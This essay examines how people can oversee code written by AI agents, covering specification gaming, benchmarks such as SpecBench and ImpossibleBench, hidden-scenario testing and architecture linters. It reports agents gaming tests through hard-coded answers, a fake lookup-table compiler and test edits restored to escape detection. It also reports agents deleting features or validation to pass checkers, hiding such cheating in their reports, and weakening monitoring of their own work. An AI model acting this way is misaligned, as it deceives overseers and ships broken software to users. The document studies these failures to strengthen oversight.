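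The pattern is much the same as in 2017, although this time agents wrote the code and the proofs. The blog post compares it with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. Such results are strong evidence for the proofs. But a bug outside the verified code can still crash a customer's server, so whoever approves a release has to know what the proofs leave out.

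### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Their framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, for example that

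P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

where ε is a risk that people are willing to accept.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification requires blood sugar to stay within a healthy range, and the verifier calculates an upper limit on the probability that it leaves that range. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI system's reasoning, just as nobody has to trust the author of a Lean proof. But people have to trust the world model, which takes the place of the assumptions about networks and disks in an ordinary software proof. If the model omits the effect of a common medicine, the verifier's certificate may be valid even though the patient is in danger.

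The main objection is that many of the harms people fear from AI can't be formally specified. Nobody has a formula that separates persuasion from manipulation, or a model that reliably predicts what an unfamiliar virus would do to a population. Verdi's assumptions about how a network delivers messages were wrong, and a network is far simpler than a society or a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that neither the world model nor the specification has to be complete. The level of detail the model needs depends on the task and the harm to be ruled out, and the model can represent uncertainty instead of making a single prediction. A specification can exclude particular harms without describing everything that people value.

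This reply is convincing for systems with a narrow job and well-understood effects, such as the pump or perhaps part of a power grid, but less so for a system that talks to millions of people about anything they like. A cautious specification could still limit such a system, for instance to a fixed set of approved answers, but the system would then lose most of its usefulness. Better AI provers wouldn't remove this difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide which effects on people are acceptable and judge whether the model predicts them well enough.

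## What happens when tests stand in for the specification

Few teams that delegate code to agents have a formal specification, let alone a proof. Most have a description in ordinary language and a set of tests. An agent can run the tests after every edit to see which ones fail, but it can't run the description. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that once agents produce more code than developers can review, oversight "collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite". In practice the tests become the specification, because people judge the program by them and the agent works until they pass.

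A finite test suite is a very weak specification. If the tests consist of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with expected outputs y₁, …, yₙ, then a program f passes if and only if

f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n

When tests stand in for the specification, any behaviour is acceptable on inputs they don't cover. Suppose a shop tests its pricing function on three orders. A correct function passes, but so does one that stores those three orders with their totals and charges nothing for any other order. Adding more tests doesn't rule out such a function, because it can store those orders too.

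Programmers have relied on tests for decades anyway. Someone whose code has to pass a thousand tests usually finds it easier to write the real function than a table of a thousand answers, and would be embarrassed to submit the table. The value of a test suite therefore depends partly on who wrote the code and why, whereas a machine-checked proof is equally good whoever the author is.

### Specification gaming

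Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying an objective as literally written without achieving its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. Two of the best known are older cases involving systems that learned by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

In a 2017 experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it when the bottom face of the red block was high off the floor, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead. According to a correction in the comments on *Specification gaming*, the reward was a fixed bonus for any height above 3 cm. Stacking the block upside down would have earned the same bonus, but flipping it was easier.

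The other case, from 2016, involves a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

These systems had no information about their designers' wishes apart from the reward. A coding agent usually has a description as well as the tests, so missing information is less of an excuse for its failures. Unlike the boat, however, it can often edit the tests. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers tend to assume an agent can't alter its own task specification. That assumption fails when the tests are files the agent can edit.

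They also expected the problem to grow as systems improve, because a better optimiser can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

### Optimising an objective that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. The agent's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, so it has gaps like those in an incomplete contract. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

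Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This would increase its score, so the optimisation wouldn't have settled yet.

This needn't leave the person worse off overall, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it does. Roughly, every extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

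Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content, but their formulas also apply to a program with four qualities. Suppose the program's value is the sum of the four, no quality can be below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The team measures only two of them, features and speed.

| Stage | Features | Speed | Security | Readability | Measured score | Total value |
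|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises throughout, but the program improves only during the first half of the work and ends up worse than it was at the start. The final loss is small here only because no quality can fall below 0, whereas a real security failure can cost a company far more than the program was worth.

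The theorem assumes that the agent cares nothing about what the objective omits and never stops optimising. Neither assumption fits coding agents well, because they have learned a good deal about decent software from human code, and an agent that already passes every test gains nothing by sacrificing more security. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do in routine work. It is a better guide to a long automated search that keeps whichever version scores highest.

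Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged, much like the frame condition that protects accounts c and d. This is difficult when nobody can list the attributes. The second is to have the person keep revising the objective while the agent works. That works only if the agent changes things slowly enough for the person to react, which is hard to arrange with a fast coding agent.

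### Thirty programs with hidden tests

Zhao and colleagues used SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks, to measure how far coding agents' test results can diverge from what the specification requires. The tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a description, starter code and visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows.

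Each visible test covers one feature. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can select rows, join two tables and group the results. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The description already calls for such combinations, so the held-out tests add no requirements, and the reference version of each program passes both sets.

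If s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests, the gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode about 2,000 times in total. They varied how the tools searched for a solution, for example by having them refine one version repeatedly or explore several branches. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings. Scores on the held-out tests varied widely, and Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on them than on the visible tests, depending on the search method.

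The gap grew with program size. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. For tasks over 25,000 lines, it was 100, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in size.

Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team couldn't use the trend to predict the gap for its own project. The programming language may also explain part of the trend, because most of the smallest tasks are in Python and nearly all of the largest are in C. But larger programs do have many more ways for features to interact, and tests of single features don't cover these interactions.

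In the most striking failure, Codex produced a C compiler that looked up stored outputs instead of compiling. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. So the automatic selection rule was at fault as well as the agent. A rule that always keeps the version with the best test results will keep a fake over a real but unfinished program if the fake scores higher.

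More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and in the worst cases it often grew. With each extra attempt, the agent may improve the program or may just find one that passes the tests without meeting the specification.

### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but much of it may have a more ordinary cause than agents gaming the tests.

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. If gaming required ingenuity, as Krakovna and colleagues expected, stronger models should have had the larger gaps. Limited programming ability would explain the observed pattern, because a weak programmer would get each feature to work separately but fail to design a program in which they work together, and so would do worse on the harder held-out tests that combine features.

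The most common kind of failure is similar. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join, because each feature had separate code. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues write that in such cases the agent is not deliberately reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits, such as the table of stored outputs, were rare.

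A program that does nothing scores 0% on both sets of tests, so its gap (Δ) is zero, while the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. Anyone who uses Δ therefore has to look at the held-out score as well.

Giving the same agents the description without any visible tests could separate the two explanations. If their held-out scores stayed the same, the tests hadn't misled them. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together but had lacked a reason to. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it barely changed. The gaps therefore probably reflect a mixture of neglect and inability, with a few real exploits.

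For a manager who has to approve a release, a report that all tests pass is equally misleading whether the model was unable to meet the specification or exploited the tests. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a stronger model should help with inability but might be better at exploiting the tests.

People can also leave a gap between the tests and the specification without anyone gaming the tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed all of GCC's "torture" suite, which has more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passed three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the compiler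 could pass it without rejecting anything. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it is more like an omission in the tests, as when a shop's tests never include an unknown jurisdiction.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to rule out inability as the reason an agent breaks its instructions to pass a test. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. For example, if the correct output for some input is 2, the altered test requires 3. They told the agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct program fails the altered test, so an agent can pass only by breaking these instructions.

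In real, multi-file projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which a test had one wrong expected value and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-function problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

Some agents passed by editing the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer. A few redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. If one test required f(2) = 4 and another required f(2) = 5, an agent could also make the function count its calls and return a different value the second time.

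The instructions specified how to handle a conflict between the description and the tests, so favouring the tests was not justified here. In everyday work, descriptions go out of date, and a failing test is often the better guide to what people want. This may explain why some models favoured the tests.

Instructions made a larger difference on the short problems than in the multi-file projects. GPT-5 passed 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests when the prompt was loose, and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. In the multi-file projects, a stricter prompt reduced its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 flag the task for a human and quit reduced the rate to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

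Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. When they made the tests read-only, agents could no longer pass by editing them but could still pass by writing code for the particular inputs in the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks because they lost useful feedback.

Newer models still do this, though how often depends heavily on the model. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on impossible versions of short, single-function problems:

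| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

Half the tasks had contradictory tests, and no model passed any of those, so Sonnet passed 43% of the other half. Every passing solution contained a special case for the faulty test. These rates come from a single company's models, and they don't show whether models are improving, because Ghosh's tasks and instructions differed from those behind GPT-5's 76%.

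Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times without the sentence, 6 times with "This session is recorded", and once with "Do not special-case tests to make them pass". It did about as well as before on the ordinary tasks, though there were only 30 of them. Adding such a sentence is easy and worthwhile, but a team can write one only for the kinds of cheating it has thought of.

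Asking the agent for a final report also helped. When Ghosh did this, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 instances of cheating, including some from a version of the experiment with a warning. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 instances. In three other runs, Sonnet changed the faulty test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and then restored the original. Only a log outside the agent's reach recorded the change, so checking the finished files would have missed it.

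### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Code that passes hidden tests may still be unfit to use, even if the AI agent that wrote it didn't try to game them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The agent couldn't see these tests, so it had little opportunity to game them.

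METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches (proposed changes to code). Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to use. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that fixing a patch that had passed would take 26 minutes on average. The original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours for the average task, so the agent had saved some work but hadn't finished the task.

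In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their own projects. The patches were meant to solve problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which METR used as the baseline. For instance, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their test scores.

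Some of the rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. A team that lets agents maintain everything would still care about broken code. It might decide that style no longer matters, but could regret that if a person had to read the code in a hurry.

The comparison put the agents at one disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the remaining problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers.

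The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are progressing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR cautions that newer models might have produced different results, so its figures are probably a poor guide to how often maintainers would reject a patch today.

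Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built to test this. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped write its criteria, which include "blockers" for faults that would stop a maintainer from accepting a patch. A patch with even one such fault scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition reported that the most capable models of the time still struggled. The company sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has little reason to exaggerate how badly agents do.

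### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, a company that sells software for managing who can access a business's systems, has gone further than most in relying on tests. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a team he co-founded there in July 2025, whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team's agents soon found that a function consisting of `return true` passes a narrow test.

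The team responded by writing scenarios, which are descriptions of how somebody would use the product from beginning to end. It often stores them outside the codebase so that the agents can't rewrite them or fit the code to them. A language model judges whether the software did what the user needed. The team's main measure is what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

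Many scenarios involve other companies' services, such as the login service Okta or the messaging service Slack. Running thousands of tests an hour against the real services would be expensive and exceed their usage limits, so the team had agents build imitations of six services. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. They also aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries that other programs use to connect to it.

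This is a more serious answer to the problem than asking for more tests. The scenarios cover whole tasks, where SpecBench's agents did worst, instead of single features. The imitations let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service.

McCarthy's account describes a method but doesn't measure its results. It gives no satisfaction score, no count of faults that reached customers, no security findings, and no comparison with a team that reviews its code. McCarthy thinks a team that spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to about $20,000 per engineer per month, and finds the approach much less interesting at that price.

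Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a language model that judges another model's code may share its blind spots. A human tester usually makes different mistakes from the programmer, which is much of why testing is useful. The objection is sound, but the paper doesn't mention two ways the team could reduce the problem: using a different company's model as the judge and having people check a sample of its verdicts.

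The imitated services raise a similar difficulty, because an agent that misreads Okta's documentation may build an imitation that behaves wrongly and a product that works with it. Verdi's developers made a comparable mistake about how networks deliver messages. Testing against existing libraries gives some protection, because other people wrote those libraries and used them with the real service.

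Stanford Law School also points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. For access software, an average may be the wrong measure. Suppose 990 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user. Satisfaction is 99% whether the ten failures are all slow pages or all cases of former employees who can still open the company's files. A customer would want a separate rule that the second kind of failure never happens, and somebody at StrongDM would have to think of that rule.

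### Keeping held-out tests independent

A held-out test is useful only while it doesn't influence the code. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues used the held-out tests only to evaluate finished programs. StrongDM's scenarios seem to guide development as well, since McCarthy writes that "specs + scenarios drive agents" until the software converges. If the agent has to try again after failing a scenario, it is optimising for that scenario even though it has never read it. Choosing the version with the best held-out score has a similar effect, just as choosing by visible score led the search software to pick the fake compiler.

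A team could avoid this by keeping two sets of scenarios, one to guide the agents and another that it runs only before a release. If the release set exposes a fault, the team can move the failed scenario to the first set and write a replacement. This takes continual work, and a team under pressure to ship will be tempted to reuse the old set.

Independent tests can then provide real evidence. Suppose a team draws 300 cases at random from the ways customers use a program, and the program handles all of them correctly. If it failed in 1% of such uses, the chance of this result would be

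0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the true failure rate is probably below 1%. But the calculation covers ordinary use and says nothing about an attacker, who looks for the rare case on purpose. A shop with one customer in 10,000 from an unknown jurisdiction would also probably draw no such order among its 300. Somebody has to add that case deliberately.

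## Who controls the architecture when agents write most of the repository

Tests show what a program does but rarely how it is put together. If an agent lets the shop's pricing function read customer records, every price may still be correct. To prevent such access, people need a way to enforce the architecture's rules on code they will never read.

### A million lines without hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes in detail how a team at OpenAI built a product with Codex, the company's coding agent. The team began in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the store of a project's files and their history, and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 changes. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of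 people at OpenAI have used the product, and it also has some outside testers.

On average, each change added about 670 lines. At the 3.5 changes per engineer per day that Lopopolo reports, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 new lines a day to keep up, without counting lines that Codex rewrote. Unlike StrongDM's team, the engineers may review code, but they don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. Codex often merges its own changes. Few checks can block a merge, because the team finds that delays set it back more than mistakes, which are easy to correct.

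OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in persuading people that agents can maintain large programs, as Böckeler points out in *Harness Engineering* (2026). Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but offers no comparison to support this and no count of faults. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, also says Lopopolo's account lacks any verification that the product behaves as it should. That is a little unfair, since Codex starts the application, reproduces bugs and records videos of its fixes. But Codex is then checking its own work, and the account doesn't report how often its checks are right.

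### How the layers work

The team divided each area of the product into six layers, in the order types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI (user interface). In the shop, the types layer might define what an order is, the repo layer might fetch the tax table, the service layer might calculate the price, and the UI layer would display it. Dependencies may run in only one direction. If the layers are numbered from 1 to 6, the rule is roughly

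for every file f that imports code from a file g: layer(g) ≤ layer(f)

The pricing service in layer 4 may therefore use the tax-table code in layer 3. The tax-table code may not use anything from the checkout page, because that page is in a higher layer, layer 6. The team permits only some of the dependencies that this formula allows. Functions that many parts need, such as login, enter through a single interface called Providers.

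Linters (programs that inspect code without running it) and structural tests enforce the rule, and neither requires anyone to read the code. A linter for this rule reads each file's import statements, identifies the layer the imported code belongs to, and rejects any import in the wrong direction. OpenAI's linters also check things like names and file sizes, and their error messages include instructions for the agent to fix the violation.

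A linter can enforce only rules that can be expressed in terms of files and imports. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 357 sentences containing dependency rules from instruction files for agents in open-source projects, and could turn only 176 into automatic checks. Other rules depend on what a piece of code is for. *ContextCov* (2026), a tool that converts instruction files into checks, uses a language model to check compliance with such rules and issues only a warning when the model finds a possible violation.

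Files that nobody has assigned to a component are another gap. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) describes a checker that can mark its whole report invalid when it finds such files, because a clean result for only part of the code could create false confidence.

### Who wrote the rules

Codex wrote the linters, the tests, the documentation and the configuration that determines which checks run. It also produced the repository's initial structure from a few existing templates, along with the first version of `AGENTS.md`, the instruction file it reads when it starts work. When Codex struggles with a task, the engineers work out which tool, rule or document is missing and have Codex write it.

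This also happens outside OpenAI. Ghimire and Damian studied 3,602 instruction files, and about a quarter showed visible traces of an agent when developers first added them. Morris expects teams to go further and have agents recommend changes to their own harness, with some changes taking effect automatically.

OpenAI's engineers still set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judge the results. They can also decide to have a rule about layers, but Codex decides what counts as breaking it when it writes the linter. Suppose the shop's linter reads ordinary import statements but misses code that the program loads by name while running. The pricing function could then use customer records and pass every check, even though the documentation forbids it.

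Such gaps are easy to leave. Ghimire and Damian deliberately counted only ordinary imports, and they describe their violation counts as lower bounds. They examined 40 rules for which their checker had found no violations and discovered that the code broke five of them.

An agent that can edit the checks can weaken them later. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work.

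A team could prevent much of this by letting agents draft linters but requiring a person to approve every change to them. The linters are probably a tiny part of a million-line repository, so reviewing them would be far less work than reviewing the product code. The approver could also add files that break each rule and confirm that the linter rejects them. Lopopolo doesn't describe either precaution.

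### Decisions that arise during building

Even if people owned every rule, they wouldn't have made every architectural decision, because many questions come up only during implementation. Swartout and Balzer argued this in 1982, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, against the view that a specification should be complete before implementation begins.

Their first reason was that the available technology may force a change to the specification. For example, in principle, a stack (a list from which a program always removes the newest item first) can grow without limit, but storing it as an array may limit its depth. Their second reason was that an implementation may suggest something worth adding. A programmer who uses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may discover that the routine supports wild cards and add them to the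 specification.

Whoever builds the system faces these questions first. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had agents build a task-management program with seven components. The specification prohibited the program's services from calling one another, so they had to communicate by publishing events. When someone commented on a task, the program had to notify the person assigned to it. But the comment service had no information about who that was and wasn't allowed to call the task service to get it.

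The specification hadn't settled how to supply the missing information. In some of the best versions, the router, which receives each request, passed it along with the comment. Other agents found workarounds, and some silently broke the rule. Each approach creates different dependencies, and people who look only at the notifications can't tell which one was used.

Data formats raise similar questions. Suppose the shop's specification requires every order to have a date but leaves the agent to decide whether to store a time zone with it. Either choice works until the shop opens abroad. After that, if the agent left the time zone out, nobody can tell which day's tax rate applied to an old order.

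Writing more constraints into the prompt helps only partly. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested two models on writing database commands subject to six constraints on the data. Even when the prompt spelled out all six, 4 of the 60 commands contained no protection. The paper therefore recommends that the database enforce the constraints itself, whatever code writes to it. A person who controls the database's rules then keeps control of the data, even if agents rewrite everything around the database.

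Error handling is harder to settle in advance because the possible errors depend on how the agent builds the program. The pricing specification covers unknown jurisdictions but not a tax table that is temporarily unreachable, which can happen only if the table is on another server. The agent could refuse the order, try again, use yesterday's rates or remove the code that reports the error. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) cites an agent that dealt with a type error by silently disabling the code that validated the data.

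Dependencies on outside software can also become part of the architecture without anyone choosing them. OpenAI's team required Codex to check the form of incoming data but didn't specify how, and Codex tended to use a library called Zod. In other cases the team had Codex rewrite part of a public library because this took less work than working around the library's behaviour. A team that rewrites library code relies less on the library's maintainers but has to find and fix the bugs in its own version.

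OpenAI's team keeps decision logs for complex work in the repository, so people can find out about some of these choices and overrule them. That seems a sensible response to Swartout and Balzer's argument. The specification doesn't have to be complete at the start if people hear about new questions while the answers are still easy to change.

### Do agents follow the structure they are given?

In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents 80 tasks that all required a web service with the same external behavior. Some tasks left its internal structure open, while others required a layered architecture, a particular database or a particular library for accessing it. The more capable agents' pass rate on individual test checks fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the least to the most constrained tasks. Requiring a layered architecture alone lowered it by about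 9 points, and requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered it by about 19.

Most of the points the agents lost came from programs that had the required structure but behaved incorrectly, often because of faulty database queries. Dente and colleagues gave a score of zero to any program that broke a structural rule, but without this penalty the average drop was still 28 points. A team that imposes a strict architecture may therefore need more testing of ordinary behaviour. These results come from early-2026 models such as GPT-5.2, and today's models would probably lose less.

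Agents that don't know the intended architecture are unlikely to arrive at it by themselves. In Canedo's experiment, an agent without architectural guidance met every functional requirement but scored 5.08 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 with guidance. The score partly measured adherence to an architecture the agent had never seen, so the size of the gap isn't surprising. The format of the guidance (prose, diagrams or code-like rules) made little difference for the two strongest models, whose average scores varied by 0.17 and 0.92 points across formats, but one weaker model's scores varied by 2.42.

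Most teams give this guidance in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from other projects. Neither developer-written nor AI-generated files significantly changed how many tasks the agents completed, and both raised costs by about 20% or more. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python projects, though its results don't rule out a modest one. The evidence on cost is mixed. Ghimire and Damian report that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the files reduced running time and the amount of text agents produced.

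A team may write an instruction file to make agents respect its conventions, not just to help them complete more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed the instructions, but the instructions may be wrong about the code. Ghimire and Damian compared 184 dependency rules with the code they covered. On the day developers wrote the rules, the code already broke 33 of them (18%). Nearly all of those rules remained broken, so an agent that reads such a file gets a description of the architecture that conflicts with the code.

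Automatic feedback seems to work much better than instructions alone. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 proposed changes and had three models try to repair each change five times. Without an external checker, they had to infer most of the rules, whereas with one they learned where each violation was and what the repair should achieve. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

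| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker | Feature removed alone | Feature removed with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 runs | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents' lack of a compiler probably made some repairs harder. Still, the improvement was large and concentrated on rules that aren't evident from the code. Once agents knew where a violation was, even the smallest model could usually repair it.

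The deletions are a form of specification gaming. If a rule says that code that handles data must not use code from a web page, an agent can remove the violation by deleting the new feature. The checker also reported deleted files, which is why the numbers in the last column are so low. When Wynter switched off that check, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs and Sonnet in 29. Some agents kept a file but deleted the validation code inside it, which satisfied the layering rule without triggering the check for deleted files.

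Agents can also rely too heavily on a checker. In one proposed change, four calls to a function were faulty, but the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, Haiku fixed only the reported call, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker.

### Drift

OpenAI's code drifted even though the team had put a lot of effort into its structure. Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as the code grew.

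They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using shared code instead of writing new helper functions. Background Codex tasks now regularly look for departures from these principles, grade the quality of each area and propose repairs. People can review most repairs in under a minute, and these merge automatically.

Import rules can't prevent this kind of drift. If the shop had five functions that round prices, all in the right layer, the linter would accept all five. A programmer who later corrected the rounding in four of them would leave customers with two different prices for the same order.

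The team's first `AGENTS.md`, which was very long, also soon filled with outdated rules, so they replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Another agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. This is useful for descriptions of how the product works but risky for rules. If code breaks an architectural rule and an agent changes the rule to match the code, the violation becomes part of the documented architecture.

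*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured drift by having agents extend their own programs through several rounds of new requirements. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version makes the later stages harder.

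They defined erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f has a complexity C(f), which counts the independent paths through it, and a length L(f) in lines. Its mass is

mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with C(f) above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two with complexity 5 and 16 lines each. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 83%. A programmer who needs to change such a program will probably have to work inside the one large function.

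Erosion rose in 77% of the runs across 15 models, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human-maintained projects. Telling agents to avoid common kinds of poor code reduced erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model, but generally didn't slow its growth. Costs per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, perhaps partly because later stages were harder.

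The comparison with people is rough because each benchmark stage adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines. Agents would therefore show faster growth per step even if their code were equally good. The agents also worked without linters, regular clean-ups or any human direction. GPT-5.5, the best model at completing stages, had an average erosion of 0.49, well below most of the others, so newer models may do better still.

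OpenAI's automated clean-up is a plausible remedy for this kind of decay, but the only evidence that it works is the company's own report. Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't yet know how coherent an entirely agent-written architecture will remain over years.

### Are agents easier to bind than people?

Defenders of this approach can reply that human teams rarely kept to their architectures either. Ghimire and Damian cite a study of 395 developers in which teams seldom checked whether code matched the intended design. They also cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later, and architects often changed the design to match the code. A linter that rejects every forbidden import is a considerable improvement on this.

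The reply is right about rules that a linter can check, but mostly because the linter enforces them, and it would bind human programmers just as firmly. There is little evidence that agents themselves follow rules more reliably than people do. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits (recorded changes) in open-source projects and found that 0.29% of agent-assisted commits introduced a violation, compared with 0.16% of the others. Only 14 commits introduced a violation, so the difference could easily be chance.

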